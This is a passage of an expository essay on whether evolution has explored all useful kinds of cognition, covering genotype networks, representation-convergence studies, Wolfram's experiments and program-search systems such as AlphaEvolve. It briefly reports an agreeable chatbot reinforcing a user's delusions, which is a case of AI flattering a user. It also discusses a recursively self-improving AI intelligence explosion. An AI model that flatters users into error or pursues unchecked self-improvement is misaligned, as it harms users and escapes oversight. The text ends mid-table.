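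An RNA molecule with 100 letters has 300 neighbours, because each letter can change to any of three others. A population confined to one sequence can sample only those 300. If it drifts through 1,000 sequences that all fold into the same shape, it may come within one mutation of nearly 300,000 others, some of which fold into shapes that weren't available at the start. Evolution in Wolfram's experiments also depended on neutral mutations, and soon stopped without them.

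A population on a genotype network can benefit from any useful phenotype it meets, so it may find many new functions even though it would probably never find a particular one. This is consistent with Chatterjee and colleagues' finding that drift on a flat landscape almost never reaches its target, because they specified the target in advance. Wolfram's rules likewise met open-ended goals more easily than exact ones.

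Genotype networks don't remove simplicity bias. A phenotype that many genotypes produce has a large network and lies next to many others, so drifting populations reach common phenotypes far more often than rare ones. *How far can you go?*, a study of enzyme design, predicts that neutral drift will matter less in modern laboratory evolution, because researchers with enough data on a landscape can jump to a distant sequence.

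Most of these models also use a set of possible genotypes, or a list of signals, that is fixed before evolution starts. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, distinguishes exploration of a fixed space from changes that introduce a new kind of ability, such as flight or vision. An animal that evolves eyes acquires signals its ancestors didn't have, and with them a new set of possible functions. Taylor argues that such changes depend largely on the materials organisms are made of and the physical laws of their environment. We can't learn much about these factors from theorems about populations.

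### What selection writes and what brains learn

The theorems limit what selection can encode in a genome, but they don't directly limit what an organism can learn during its life, because learning can use information that isn't available to selection.

Someone who can see individual cases of a parity function, with their correct answers, can work out which signals are on its unknown list. If only signal 1 is on and the answer is "yes", signal 1 must be on the list. If signals 1 and 2 are on and the answer is still "yes", signal 2 isn't on the list. If signals 2 and 3 are on and the answer is "yes", signal 3 is. With random cases, each answer gives an equation, and standard algebra can solve the equations together. A little over 200 cases are usually enough to identify a list of 200 signals, compared with about 10^56 tests for selection. Once people know the list, they can compute the function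 by counting the listed signals that are on.

No genome had to encode that parity function or the multiplication of 50-digit numbers. The human genome couldn't hold all of a person's abilities. Its three billion letters amount to about six billion bits, less than one bit for every 10,000 synapses in the brain. Nor could it list the right reply to everything someone might say. Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015), in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, point out that a table of answers for even modest conversations wouldn't fit in the observable universe.

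Some theory supports the idea that evolution would favour general abilities. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* compares several accounts of how minds cope with hard problems. In some, evolution equips the mind with specialised modules or a toolbox of quick rules. These make thinking easier, but the paper proves that choosing the right modules or rules is intractable for evolution. Selecting a general problem-solving ability is tractable, although the problems remain hard for the brain. The proof shows only that computational difficulty doesn't rule out human intelligence having evolved this way, not that it did.

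Valiant treats evolution and individual learning as parts of one process. On this view, an organism's knowledge is what its ancestors learned through selection over billions of years plus what it has learned since conception. He conjectures that even if biological evolution is more powerful than his model, it can acquire only what an efficient learner could acquire from examples.

But learning from examples also has limits, for machines as much as for people. If a tenth of the answers in the parity puzzle are wrong, the algebraic method fails, and nobody knows an efficient alternative that works for long lists. Other classes of function are so rich that learning them efficiently would break codes that cryptographers believe to be secure.

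So a proof that evolution can't find a function isn't evidence that human minds can't use it. The capability claim requires functions that evolved learners can't find either. Selection may have missed better ways of learning, or evolved learners may differ from computers mostly in speed. Solving the 200-signal puzzle with pencil and paper takes at least a million small steps, or weeks of work, but a computer can do it in a fraction of a second.

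## Kinds of cognition evolution has not produced, and whether AI produces them

If evolution has missed better ways of learning, they belong to kinds of mind that no organism has. In his 1984 essay "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed that researchers study such minds together with existing ones. His space includes animals, extraterrestrials and every AI that people might build. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan notes in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018) that it also includes forms of evolved intelligence that are possible but have never occurred.

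According to Yampolskiy, Sloman wanted to survey what different minds can do and then explain their abilities by how they work. He thought the space of possible minds had many discontinuities, rather than a simple division between things with minds and things without them or a smooth scale.

Later writers described the whole space of possible minds without surveying it. Yudkowsky sketched a huge map of minds, with all humans in a tiny circle in one corner and all biological life in another tiny circle around it. Natural selection lies outside this map, in a wider space of optimisation processes, because it builds complex machinery without having a mind. Ivan Havel proposed a space with one axis for every conceivable ability, including unknown ones. These sketches illustrate the claim that the space far exceeds what evolution has explored, but they give no evidence for it, since nobody has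 measured the circles or listed the axes.

### Three maps of cognition

Solé and colleagues use fewer axes and plot real systems on them. Each of their maps is a morphospace, a diagram that has traits as its axes and shows which combinations exist.

| Map | Axes | Some of the systems on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition without neurons | spatial, computational and developmental complexity | bacteria, slime mould, the immune system, organoids, xenobots |
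| Nervous systems and artificial agents | agency, computational complexity, interaction between agents | insect colonies, humans, robot swarms |
| Pairs of humans and AI | complexity of the AI, human control, depth of exchange | the early chatbot ELIZA, companion robots, large language models |

Organoids are lab-grown clusters of cells that reproduce features of organs. Xenobots are small moving constructs built from animal cells. The choice of axes isn't fully settled, because one axis of the third map is the complexity of human cognition in the caption but human control in the text.

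Slime mould shows how a system can do something new in surroundings that it did not evolve in. It is a single giant cell that spreads through a network of tubes. On open ground it grows irregularly, but in a maze with food it settles on short paths between the food sources. In Solé and colleagues' model, sending a flow Q through a tube of length L and conductivity D takes energy in proportion to LQ²/D. A route twice as long therefore takes twice the energy, so the mould saves energy by reinforcing the shorter one. The mould never represents the maze, and the experimenter's walls help produce the solution. Solé and colleagues therefore treat the mould and maze together as a hybrid system.

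On the second map, artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency, while organisms range from very little agency up to the human level. Agency here means a system's capacity to regulate its dealings with its environment so that it continues to exist as an organised whole. The formal version is:

A = |∂J/∂π|

In this formula, π is the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. J is its expected total viability over a period, where viability means distance from a breakdown such as running out of energy. Agency is high if changing the policy would greatly change the system's prospects of survival. A bacterium has high agency because it starves if it swims away from food. A chess program keeps running after it loses, and its owners can copy, pause or restart it, so its agency is close to zero however well it plays.

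The gap on the map therefore follows partly from the definition. An AI could complete months of difficult work and still score near zero if its operators would keep it running no matter what it did. Engineers can also give a machine some agency without making it very intelligent. In the early days of cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, Ross Ashby built the homeostat, which randomly rearranged its own connections whenever it left its stable range.

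The third map shows how quickly an empty region can fill. For most of the history of computing, no machine combined high cognitive complexity with rich conversation, but large language models now do. But one new region on this map contains what Solé and colleagues call the "humanbot", a person so attached to an agreeable chatbot that the two reinforce each other's errors or delusions. Evolution never produced this kind of cognition, and it's worse than how people think alone.

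Solé and colleagues state that the positions are only relative and that the spaces have no metric, or rule for measuring distances. The first map shows which organisms rank above others in computational complexity, but not by how much. Stretching an axis would enlarge the empty regions without adding any information about the systems. So the maps identify missing combinations of traits, but we can't use the empty area to estimate how much evolution has missed.

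### Why evolution may have left regions empty

Solé and colleagues don't regard the empty parts of the first map as impossible. They suggest that evolutionary history, the energy available to organisms and the ecological roles organisms fill confine evolution to a narrow set of designs. Researchers also tend to build and study systems made of familiar materials that work on familiar timescales, which leaves further gaps.

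The vertebrate eye shows the effect of evolutionary history. Its nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. In an octopus's eye the fibres run behind these cells, so there is no blind spot. A vertebrate lineage changing to the octopus's layout would probably have to pass through forms that saw badly but still survived and reproduced, whereas an engineer can switch a machine off and rebuild it.

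Yet organisms replace their own parts throughout life while remaining the same individual, and Solé and colleagues say no artificial system comes close to doing this. The need to survive at every stage rules out some designs, but it has also produced abilities that engineers can't match.

Energy limits what a brain can do. A human brain uses about 20 of the roughly 100 watts the body uses at rest. If it used ten times as much, a person would need nearly three times as much food. Organisms also build with a limited set of materials. They have no silicon transistors, and their nerves send signals by moving charged atoms across membranes rather than electrons through metal wires.

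Neurons are also slow. Each takes a few milliseconds to respond, according to Wolfram. The table compares the brain with round figures for electronics.

| | Human brain | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Basic units | about 10^11 neurons | about 10^11 transistors on a large AI chip |
| Time for one step | a few milliseconds | less than a nanosecond |
| Speed of signals | up to about 100 metres a second | more than 10^8 metres a second in a cable |
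| Power | about 20 watts | about 1,000 watts for a large AI chip |

The first row compares unlike units. A neuron has about 1,000 connections on average, whereas a transistor is a simple switch, and a chip needs many transistors to imitate one neuron. But transistors are more than a million times faster, so a machine can spend many steps on each neuron and still keep up with it.

A human brain would need about 10^22 connections, instead of the 10^14 it has, to link every neuron directly to every other. Even with sparse wiring, connections take up a larger share of a brain's volume as the number of neurons grows. Wolfram thinks the folds of large brains probably shorten the average connection, and he notes that animals with smaller brains generally react faster.

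A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide, and would take 15 milliseconds to cross one ten times as wide. A signal can cross a data centre 150 metres wide in about a microsecond, so a computer the size of a building can coordinate its parts faster than a brain can. Evolution has not produced such systems for physical reasons, so their absence from nature doesn't mean they are useless.

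### The case that evolution found most of what works

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions, is the best biological evidence that few of the kinds of cognition evolution has not produced would be useful. If lineages keep arriving at the same solutions, there may not be many good ones. Vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved eyes that focus light through a lens onto a sheet of receptors. Apes and crows, whose last common ancestor lived about 300 million years ago, separately evolved tool use and flexible problem-solving. A crow's brain supports some of the same abilities as an ape's even though it lacks the six-layered cortex that mammals have.

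But crows and apes inherited neurons, synapses and the main divisions of the brain from that common ancestor, and they faced similar problems of finding food and living in groups. Convergence shows which designs evolution easily reaches from such a starting point, but it is much weaker evidence about designs evolution can't reach. Some abilities have also appeared only once. No other living species is known to have anything like human grammar, for example, so convergence gives us little idea of how common minds at or above the human level might be.

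In *The Future of Computation* (2005), the physicist Apoorva Patel argued that evolution has had "plenty of time" over billions of years to experiment with physical ways of processing information, and that it has selected the best of the available options. Single cells use molecules that diffuse and bind. Multicellular animals added electrochemical signals in nerves, and societies added light and sound. Each new physical means led to new ways of storing information and carrying out tasks.

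Patel also gave a reason to expect evolution and engineers to reach similar solutions. Every computer has to limit its errors while using little space, time and energy, and these aims often conflict. A code with few symbols is a good compromise, because a device can keep two states further apart than ten, so errors are less frequent. Such a code also needs fewer rules: a multiplication table for single digits is ten-by-ten in decimal but only two-by-two in binary.

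However, Patel thought that people who worked out the underlying principles could find efficient methods much faster than evolution, and that they should look beyond electrical circuits. He called evolution "rather blind" because mutations build a combination first and selection tests it afterwards. The last entries on his list are books and computers, which life produced only through human technology. His argument is a good reason to think evolved solutions work well with the materials that cells can make, but other materials could allow better ones.

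### Whether AI models are becoming alike

Current AI is built from different materials than brains, but it learns largely from what people have written, drawn and photographed, so it may have stayed close to human cognition. One way to test this is to compare the representations inside different systems. A representation is the list of numbers a neural network computes for an input. If we plot each list as a point in space, inputs the network treats as similar lie close together.

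In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when their designs and types of training data differ. They tested this by giving images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each of 1,000 image-caption pairs, they counted how many of the pair's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. More capable models shared more neighbours. The score is the average fraction shared, so two models that share three neighbours for every pair score 0.3. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance.

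*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and includes the human brain among the systems that converge. But several studies from the same year disagree about what, if anything, is converging.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Some measures compare the whole arrangement of two networks' representations. One of them, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all the inputs in one network with those in the other. Even for unrelated networks, the CKA score rises with the number of dimensions in the representations relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so two 12-layer networks have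 144 chances of a high score and two 40-layer networks have 1,600.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that captions no longer matched their images, and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. Most of the convergence found by global measures disappeared. Inputs still had similar neighbours in different models, but the distances between neighbours did not match. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

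The correction may remove too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that it changed the trend for the LLaMA-1 language models from 0.68 to -0.85. They could predict this fall from features of the individual models, without knowing how well pairs of models matched. When they compared fixed layers in the middle or at the end of the networks, the correction did not change the trend's direction. They conclude that whether models converge globally "remains open".

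Shi and colleagues also examined an objection by Koepke and colleagues, who found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of test inputs. Ten neighbours out of 1,000 inputs are the closest 1%, but ten out of 100,000 are the closest 0.01%, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stayed nearly stable in some of their tests.

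Another difficulty is that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out, neighbour overlap is local and CKA is global, but they also compare different things. Neighbour overlap depends on the order of distances, while CKA depends on their sizes. If one model's distances were the squares of another's, the two models would have the same neighbours for every point but still differ under CKA.

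The paper's alternative test links all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every point, and counts how many links two models share. The test found convergence in these trees, which span the whole set of inputs. But Shi and colleagues calculated that about 88% of the shared links in the models they studied joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to the local evidence.

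*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that no one can judge the hypothesis until its supporters specify what counts as the same representation. A loose standard makes agreement almost automatic. If a network represents 1,000 inputs in 4,000 dimensions, a linear transformation can usually move its points onto those of any other network. Most pairs of real models would fail a strict standard that requires equal distances between points. The result also depends on the inputs, because two models may agree on photographs of animals and disagree on other inputs.

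These disputes concern how networks represent inputs, but a mind also has to use them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models were most alike in the layers that process the input, before they reach a decision, and the similarity was strongest on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Networks with random parameters scored 0.864 on CKA, a measure of similarity, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so much of the similarity came from their shared architecture. Gröger and colleagues found that chance inflates CKA scores, which may affect these figures. Even so, two models can represent a problem similarly and then reason about it differently.

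*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that a spurious correlation can look like a shared representation. It suggests that researchers rule this out by studying how a system uses its internal states to carry out a task. Shared data could also explain much of the agreement. People chose what to photograph and how to describe it, so models trained on those photographs and descriptions may have converged on human interests rather than on reality.

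### Language models and brain recordings

*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) describes a more direct method that researchers use to compare language models with brains. People listen to or read a text while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood flow caused by neural activity. The language model processes the same text, and researchers fit a linear formula that predicts the activity in each small block of brain tissue from the model's representations. They then test the formula on stories that weren't used to fit it, measuring how closely its predictions correlate with the recordings.

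*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests a prediction of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis about these scores. If brains also represent the shared structure of reality, then anything that leads models to represent that structure more closely, such as greater size or competence, should make them better at predicting brain activity.

But a model can predict brain activity without working like a brain. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predicted activity across a wide network of brain regions in three languages. The pattern hardly changed from layer to layer, although early and late layers should have matched different regions if the models processed language in the same stages as the brain. Two popular explanations, that brains and models both predict upcoming words and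 that both compress information, also didn't explain how well each layer matched. The match may mostly reflect the meanings of words, which a model could capture without processing language as the brain does.

Training affects the match as well. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models that researchers adjusted either to keep or to lose their match with brain recordings. The models adjusted to lose it predicted brain activity much less well, especially in regions that handle language. Gröger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a formula with many dimensions can inflate match scores and may fail to identify the models that are really brain-like.

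In Katherine Mangu-Ward's 2024 interview *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, Wolfram said neural networks do well on language because people invented language and the networks are built and operate much like brains. He added that there is "no guarantee that brainlike things can understand the natural world", where computational irreducibility often rules out shortcuts.

In his 2025 essay on bigger brains, Stephen Wolfram argued that the biological details hardly matter as long as a system has many inputs and few outputs, does irreducible computation inside, learns from the world as it is, and is large enough. He mentioned one difference, that brains learn while they think, whereas current language models learn first and think later.

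Neural networks have had more success with the natural world than Wolfram's remarks suggest. For example, they can predict the shapes of many proteins from their sequences, and proteins aren't a human invention. Wolfram could reply that protein folding contains a pocket of reducibility that a brain-like system can use. Recent AI results in mathematics don't settle the question either, because mathematics is at least partly a human invention.

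Whether AI falls outside the range of biological minds depends on which traits we compare. Unlike any animal, an AI system can make exact copies of itself and combines very fast computation with little stake in its own survival. But current AI's concepts seem to have stayed close to those of the people whose work it learned from.

### Wolfram's interconcept space

In *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds* (2023), Wolfram used an image generator to look for what lies beyond human concepts. The program converts a phrase such as "a cat in a party hat" into an array of 2,304 numbers. It then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the array, until a picture of a cat appears. Wolfram also gave it arrays that didn't correspond to any phrase.

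Close to the original array, the program still drew cats, though they became stranger as he moved away. Beyond a certain distance, he saw mostly abstract patterns. He describes each concept as a small island and calls everything between the islands "interconcept space". He estimates that one island takes up about 10^-600 of the whole space.

That figure reflects the number of dimensions more than how little people have explored. Halving a region's width in each of 2,000 dimensions divides its volume by 2^2000, or about 10^600. An island spanning 99% of the full width in each of 2,304 dimensions would still fill only about one ten-billionth of the space's volume. A machine's concepts, or any others that covered less than the full width, would also fill only a tiny fraction of it.

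Interconcept space is also less alien than its name suggests, because the program learned from billions of images that people put on the web. Wolfram therefore calls the space "human-aligned". When he sampled random points, he often found distorted people, including many headless torsos, which he attributes to fashion photographs.

To get further from human concepts, Wolfram altered the network itself, which has 391 modules and nearly a billion connection strengths. Setting all the strengths in one module to zero sometimes changed only the cat's expression and sometimes removed the cat. Without the first or last module, the network produced only noise. He also added randomness to every connection in steps of 1%, and the picture gradually faded.

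Wolfram treats the altered networks as rough approximations of alien minds. But he compares the changes to strokes and tumours, and a damaged mind is a poor guide to a well-functioning alien one. He also judged the results by looking at them, and we can't learn that way whether an unfamiliar picture means anything to the system that made it.

He is right that people can overlook a useful pattern because they have no name for it. Mosaic makers created nested patterns in the early 1200s, but nobody seems to have discussed such patterns systematically until the theory of fractals developed in the late twentieth century. Machine search has also produced unfamiliar designs that work. To find out whether any of the altered networks also work, someone would have to give them a task and measure how well they do it.

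## How machines search for programs and what they have found

Once someone has set a task and a way to measure success, the simplest search is to try every program. This quickly becomes impractical because each extra bit doubles the number of programs. There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, programs of 100 bits. A machine that tested 10^18 a second would need about 40,000 years to test them all. The fastest supercomputers perform only about 10^18 arithmetic operations a second, so they could match that rate only if each test took a single operation. At the same rate, testing all programs of 120 bits, the length of 15 characters of text, would take about 42 billion years, three times the age of the universe.

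Real tests take longer, because the machine has to run each program and there is no general way to tell whether one that is still running will ever stop. The mathematician Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, gets round this by running all programs in turns and giving shorter ones more time. In round k, a program of L bits runs for 2^(k-L) steps, so each extra bit halves the time a program gets. The search ends when some program produces an answer that passes a check. Suppose a 20-bit program solves the problem in 1,024 steps. It first gets that many steps in round 30, and by the end of that round the whole search has taken at most about two billion steps.

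Levin's search takes 2^L times as long as the program it finds, apart from a small constant factor, where L is the program's length in bits. For a task such as factoring, L stays the same however large the number is, so on large enough numbers the search is only a fixed factor slower than the best possible method, even if nobody has discovered that method. This makes the search claim true in a technical sense for any problem with checkable answers. But if the best program is 1,000 bits long, the fixed factor is about 10^301, so a practical search has to use some knowledge of where good programs are.

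### The no-free-lunch theorem

No such knowledge helps on every problem. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem for search, which shows that all methods, including random guessing, do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, provided that none tests the same candidate twice. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning, which the three-input Boolean functions illustrate. If a learner has seen the correct output for seven of the eight input combinations, exactly two of the 256 functions fit what it has seen, and they disagree about the eighth output. If all functions are equally likely, a brain or a neural network will predict that output correctly half the time, the same as a coin toss.

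François Chollet, an AI researcher who later created the ARC puzzles for testing abstract reasoning, used the theorem in his 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". In an intelligence explosion, an AI would repeatedly use its growing ability to improve its own design, and would soon far surpass humans. Chollet argued that because no method is best at every problem, intelligence is always specialised, and human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human. On this view, an AI can't keep raising its general intelligence, because no such quantity exists.

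Yudkowsky replied that the theorem averages over all conceivable problems, nearly all of which are random noise, while the real universe is highly ordered. In any universe like ours, a learner that expects order will beat one that doesn't. He also pointed out that people build rockets and nuclear reactors, although nothing in their ancestors' lives selected for those abilities.

Yudkowsky is right that if the theorem ruled out an AI that learns better than people across the board, it would also rule out people who learn better than worms. But this doesn't establish how much better than the human brain a learner could be. A weaker form of Chollet's point also holds, since a learner gains only as far as its built-in expectations match the world. Chollet also argued that a mind's surroundings limit it, and those arguments don't depend on the theorem.

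### Why learning does better than enumeration

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters until its errors on a set of examples are small. Large networks have billions of parameters, so trying every setting is impossible, but training finds useful settings in weeks or months.

Part of the reason is that the computer can calculate which way to move each parameter instead of guessing. It calculates the gradient, a list showing how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. Finding this by trial would take a separate run for every parameter. Backpropagation, the standard method, works backwards through the network from the error at the output, reusing the result from each layer for the layer before. This usually takes about as much computation as two or three ordinary runs, even if there are a billion parameters.

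Reusable parts shorten the search even more. If a 100-bit program consists of five 20-bit parts and each part can be tested separately, a search needs at most about five million tests instead of 10^30. This works only if the search can tell that a part is right before the whole is finished. Valiant's model of selection can't find parity functions because a partly correct list of signals predicts parity no better than chance. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that gradient training also fails on long parities, because a gradient is an average over many examples and this average is almost the same whichever list of signals is correct.

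Neural networks also have a simplicity bias. There are about 10^38 Boolean functions of seven inputs, so if random parameters produced each with equal probability, no function would turn up twice in any feasible sample. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues found in 2018 that a small network with random parameters produced some functions repeatedly, and that these functions were simple. In 2025 Chris Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by changing how they set the initial parameters. The altered networks could still fit their training examples, but they did worse on new examples when the target function was simple.

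This gives Yudkowsky's reply some experimental support. Far more complicated functions than simple ones fit any set of examples, so a learner with no preference among them would almost always pick a complicated one and fail on new cases. The bias toward simple functions helps because many real tasks have simple regularities.

### Wolfram's models of machine learning

Wolfram's August 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* explains the success of training differently. He replaced the neural network with a "rule array", a grid in which each cell follows one of two cellular automaton rules at each step. The choice of rule serves as a connection strength. Training flips one choice at random and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse, as in his models of evolution.

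One array combined AND and XOR rules and had to produce a pattern that lasted exactly 30 steps. The run took 1,705 mutations, 780 of which contributed to the final array. After 50,000 mutations, another array had learned a good approximation to a function with sudden jumps. When Wolfram instead made the best single change each time, the search for this function soon got stuck from almost every starting point.

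Finding the best change also took a lot of computation. An array with n rows and n columns has n² possible flips, and testing each one means updating n² cells, so one training step takes n⁴ updates. For a 100-by-100 array, that is 100 million. Wolfram worked out an approximate version of backpropagation for these arrays that takes much less computation, even though calculus doesn't directly apply to cells with no in-between values.

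The trained arrays looked messy. In one lifetime task, a person could get the right answer by correctly placing a single instance of the second rule, but mutation normally produced a complicated arrangement instead that happened to work. Wolfram concludes that machine learning uses behaviour "already out there" in the space of programs.

In one sense this is true of every program, including those that engineers write line by line, because program space already contains them all. The testable part of the claim is that trained systems generally have no structure a person could follow. Some do have such a structure. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had learned to add numbers on a 113-hour clock. It represented the numbers as angles and added them using trigonometric identities. In his 2025 work on the rulial ensemble, Wolfram himself also found recognisable mechanisms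 in rules evolved towards simple goals.

Wolfram found that mutation could build AND-XOR arrays for all 128 three-input functions that such arrays can represent, which are those that return 0 when all inputs are 0. He took this as evidence that almost any system can learn almost any function. But with three inputs there are only eight parity functions, so chance can find the right one. With 200 signals, Valiant's limit on selection applies to this kind of training too. Even if many programs are available, as Wolfram says, training may not be able to reach them.

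### What exhaustive search has found

Trying every program works when the programs are very small. Wolfram found rule 30 in the early 1980s by running the elementary cellular automata and looking at pictures of the results. His software Mathematica later used the rule for years to generate random numbers.

In 2000 he searched for the shortest axiom for Boolean logic, a single equation from which all the other laws of logic follow. He used only the operation NAND, written here as a dot, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. He generated equations in order of length and discarded those that also held for operations with different laws. An automated theorem prover then derived the standard axioms from this one:

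((p · q) · r) · (p · ((p · r) · p)) = r

If p is 0, the left bracket reduces to "not r" and the right bracket to 1, and the NAND of the two is r. A person would be unlikely to guess this equation, and its proof is long and hard for people to follow. The equation uses NAND six times, and Wolfram found that no shorter one would work.

In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, published in January 2026, Wolfram applied the same approach to Turing machines. The P versus NP question is, roughly, whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Each of his machines starts with a whole number in binary on its tape and halts when its head moves past the right-hand end. The digits left on the tape are the output.

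| Number of states | Machines | Machines that halt for every input | Different functions they compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 2,017 | 189 |
| 3 | 2,985,984 | about 1,455,560 | 18,429 |

The counts for three states depend on cut-offs, because a machine could still fail on an input above two million or halt only after more than 100 million steps.

About 7% of the three-state machines (210,792) compute the most common function, which returns its input unchanged. About 13,000 machines compute functions that no other three-state machine computes, apart from an equivalent twin. A randomly chosen machine is therefore much more likely to compute the simplest function than any other, as is also true of neural networks with random parameters.

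Exhaustive search can also prove that a set of programs contains nothing better than the best one found, which training can't do. One function adds a small repeating correction to its input, and the fastest three-state machine that computes it takes exponential time. Of the roughly 4.3 billion four-state machines, 2,220 compute the same function, and one of them needs no more than seven steps, even for large inputs. But searching larger machines helps only if one of them contains a shortcut, and often none does. Machine 600720 runs for 315,391 steps on the input 34 and writes a number with 346 digits, and no four-state machine computes its function appreciably faster.

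Wolfram's catalogue also shows how little the smallest programs can do. Seventeen two-state machines add 1 to any number, and 14 three-state machines add 2, but no three-state machine adds 3. No machine with four or fewer states doubles its input, which in this format means moving every digit one place to the left. There are about 10^32 ten-state machines, which is more than the number of 100-bit programs, and testing all the 100-bit programs would take 40,000 years.

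Testing a program on examples can give the wrong answer too. One three-state machine halts for every input up to 150 and then runs forever on 151. A search that tested it only on the first 150 inputs would accept it.

### Searches guided by a score

To find larger programs, a search needs a score that shows which partial solutions are better. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one without a clock. Each design was a list of 1,800 bits that set up 100 cells on a programmable chip, so there were about 10^542 possible designs. Thompson tested each candidate on the chip itself, 50 per generation, and had a working circuit after roughly 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests.

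Thompson could disable most of the cells without harm. A few others had no visible connection to the output, but disabling them made the circuit work worse, apparently because it relied on physical effects that engineers normally design out. The circuit also worked less well on a different part of the chip. Evolution had produced a design outside ordinary engineering, but one suited only to the conditions in which Thompson had scored it.

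Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) searched for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. It treated the problem as a game in which each move used one multiplication, and a neural network learned which moves to try. The usual method for four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaTensor found one that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In the same arithmetic, it lowered the number for five-by-five matrices from 98 to 96. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reached 95 by applying a much simpler random search to AlphaTensor's solution.

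AlphaDev (2023), also from DeepMind, built short sorting programs one machine instruction at a time. It cut a routine for sorting three numbers from 18 instructions to 17, and one for five numbers from 46 to 42. Programmers added its routines to a standard library for the language C++. The routines sorted long lists less than 2% faster.

In 2024 Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton and its collaborators described a system that designs the metal structures that guide signals on radio chips. The system divides an area into a grid of small squares and searches for which ones to fill with metal. Even a 16-by-16 grid has about 10^77 possible patterns, and a full physical simulation of each would be slow. The group therefore trained a neural network to predict how a pattern would behave and used the predictions to guide the search. The layouts look almost random, and Sengupta said people can't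 really understand them. Chips built from such layouts worked well, but he warned that the software can produce faulty designs that people have to correct.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

In AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, a large language model proposes the changes that earlier systems made at random. The user describes the problem in words and supplies a first program, typically a naive solution (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). The user also typically supplies the evaluator, which is code that scores candidates (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

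The system then repeats a cycle, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes in a study of software for computing on encrypted data:

1. It selects some earlier programs and prompts.
2. The language model suggests changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
4. The best correct ones join the stored population.

If the system kept only the highest scorers, the population would soon consist of near-copies of one another. AlphaEvolve can prevent this by dividing the population into separate "islands", or by keeping the best program of each length or level of complexity.

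AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. AlphaTensor's method uses 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. DeepMind reported that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) also lists hardware circuit design and improvements to compiler-generated code as applications.

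Much of AlphaEvolve's advantage comes from its language model, which has learned from a vast amount of human code, so its suggestions are usually close to programs that work. Chatterjee and colleagues' regeneration process gets its speed in a similar way, by starting each new search a few mutations from the target. AlphaEvolve's successes are therefore weak evidence that machines can search far from anything people have written.

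A successful search also takes a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding rewards that led it to valid solutions. They often couldn't specify exactly what they wanted in advance and worked it out from early results.

Newer systems have made the method more widely available. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. In a more controlled comparison, under matched conditions, it outperformed two other open-source systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites a March 2026 version of CodeEvolve and a system from the same month called EvoX. EvoX's full title describes it as "meta-evolution", which usually means that the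 search procedure evolves along with the programs.

The table shows where the goal and the score came from in each search.

| Search | Who set the goal | What the score measured |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | nobody in advance | nothing; Wolfram judged the pictures by eye |
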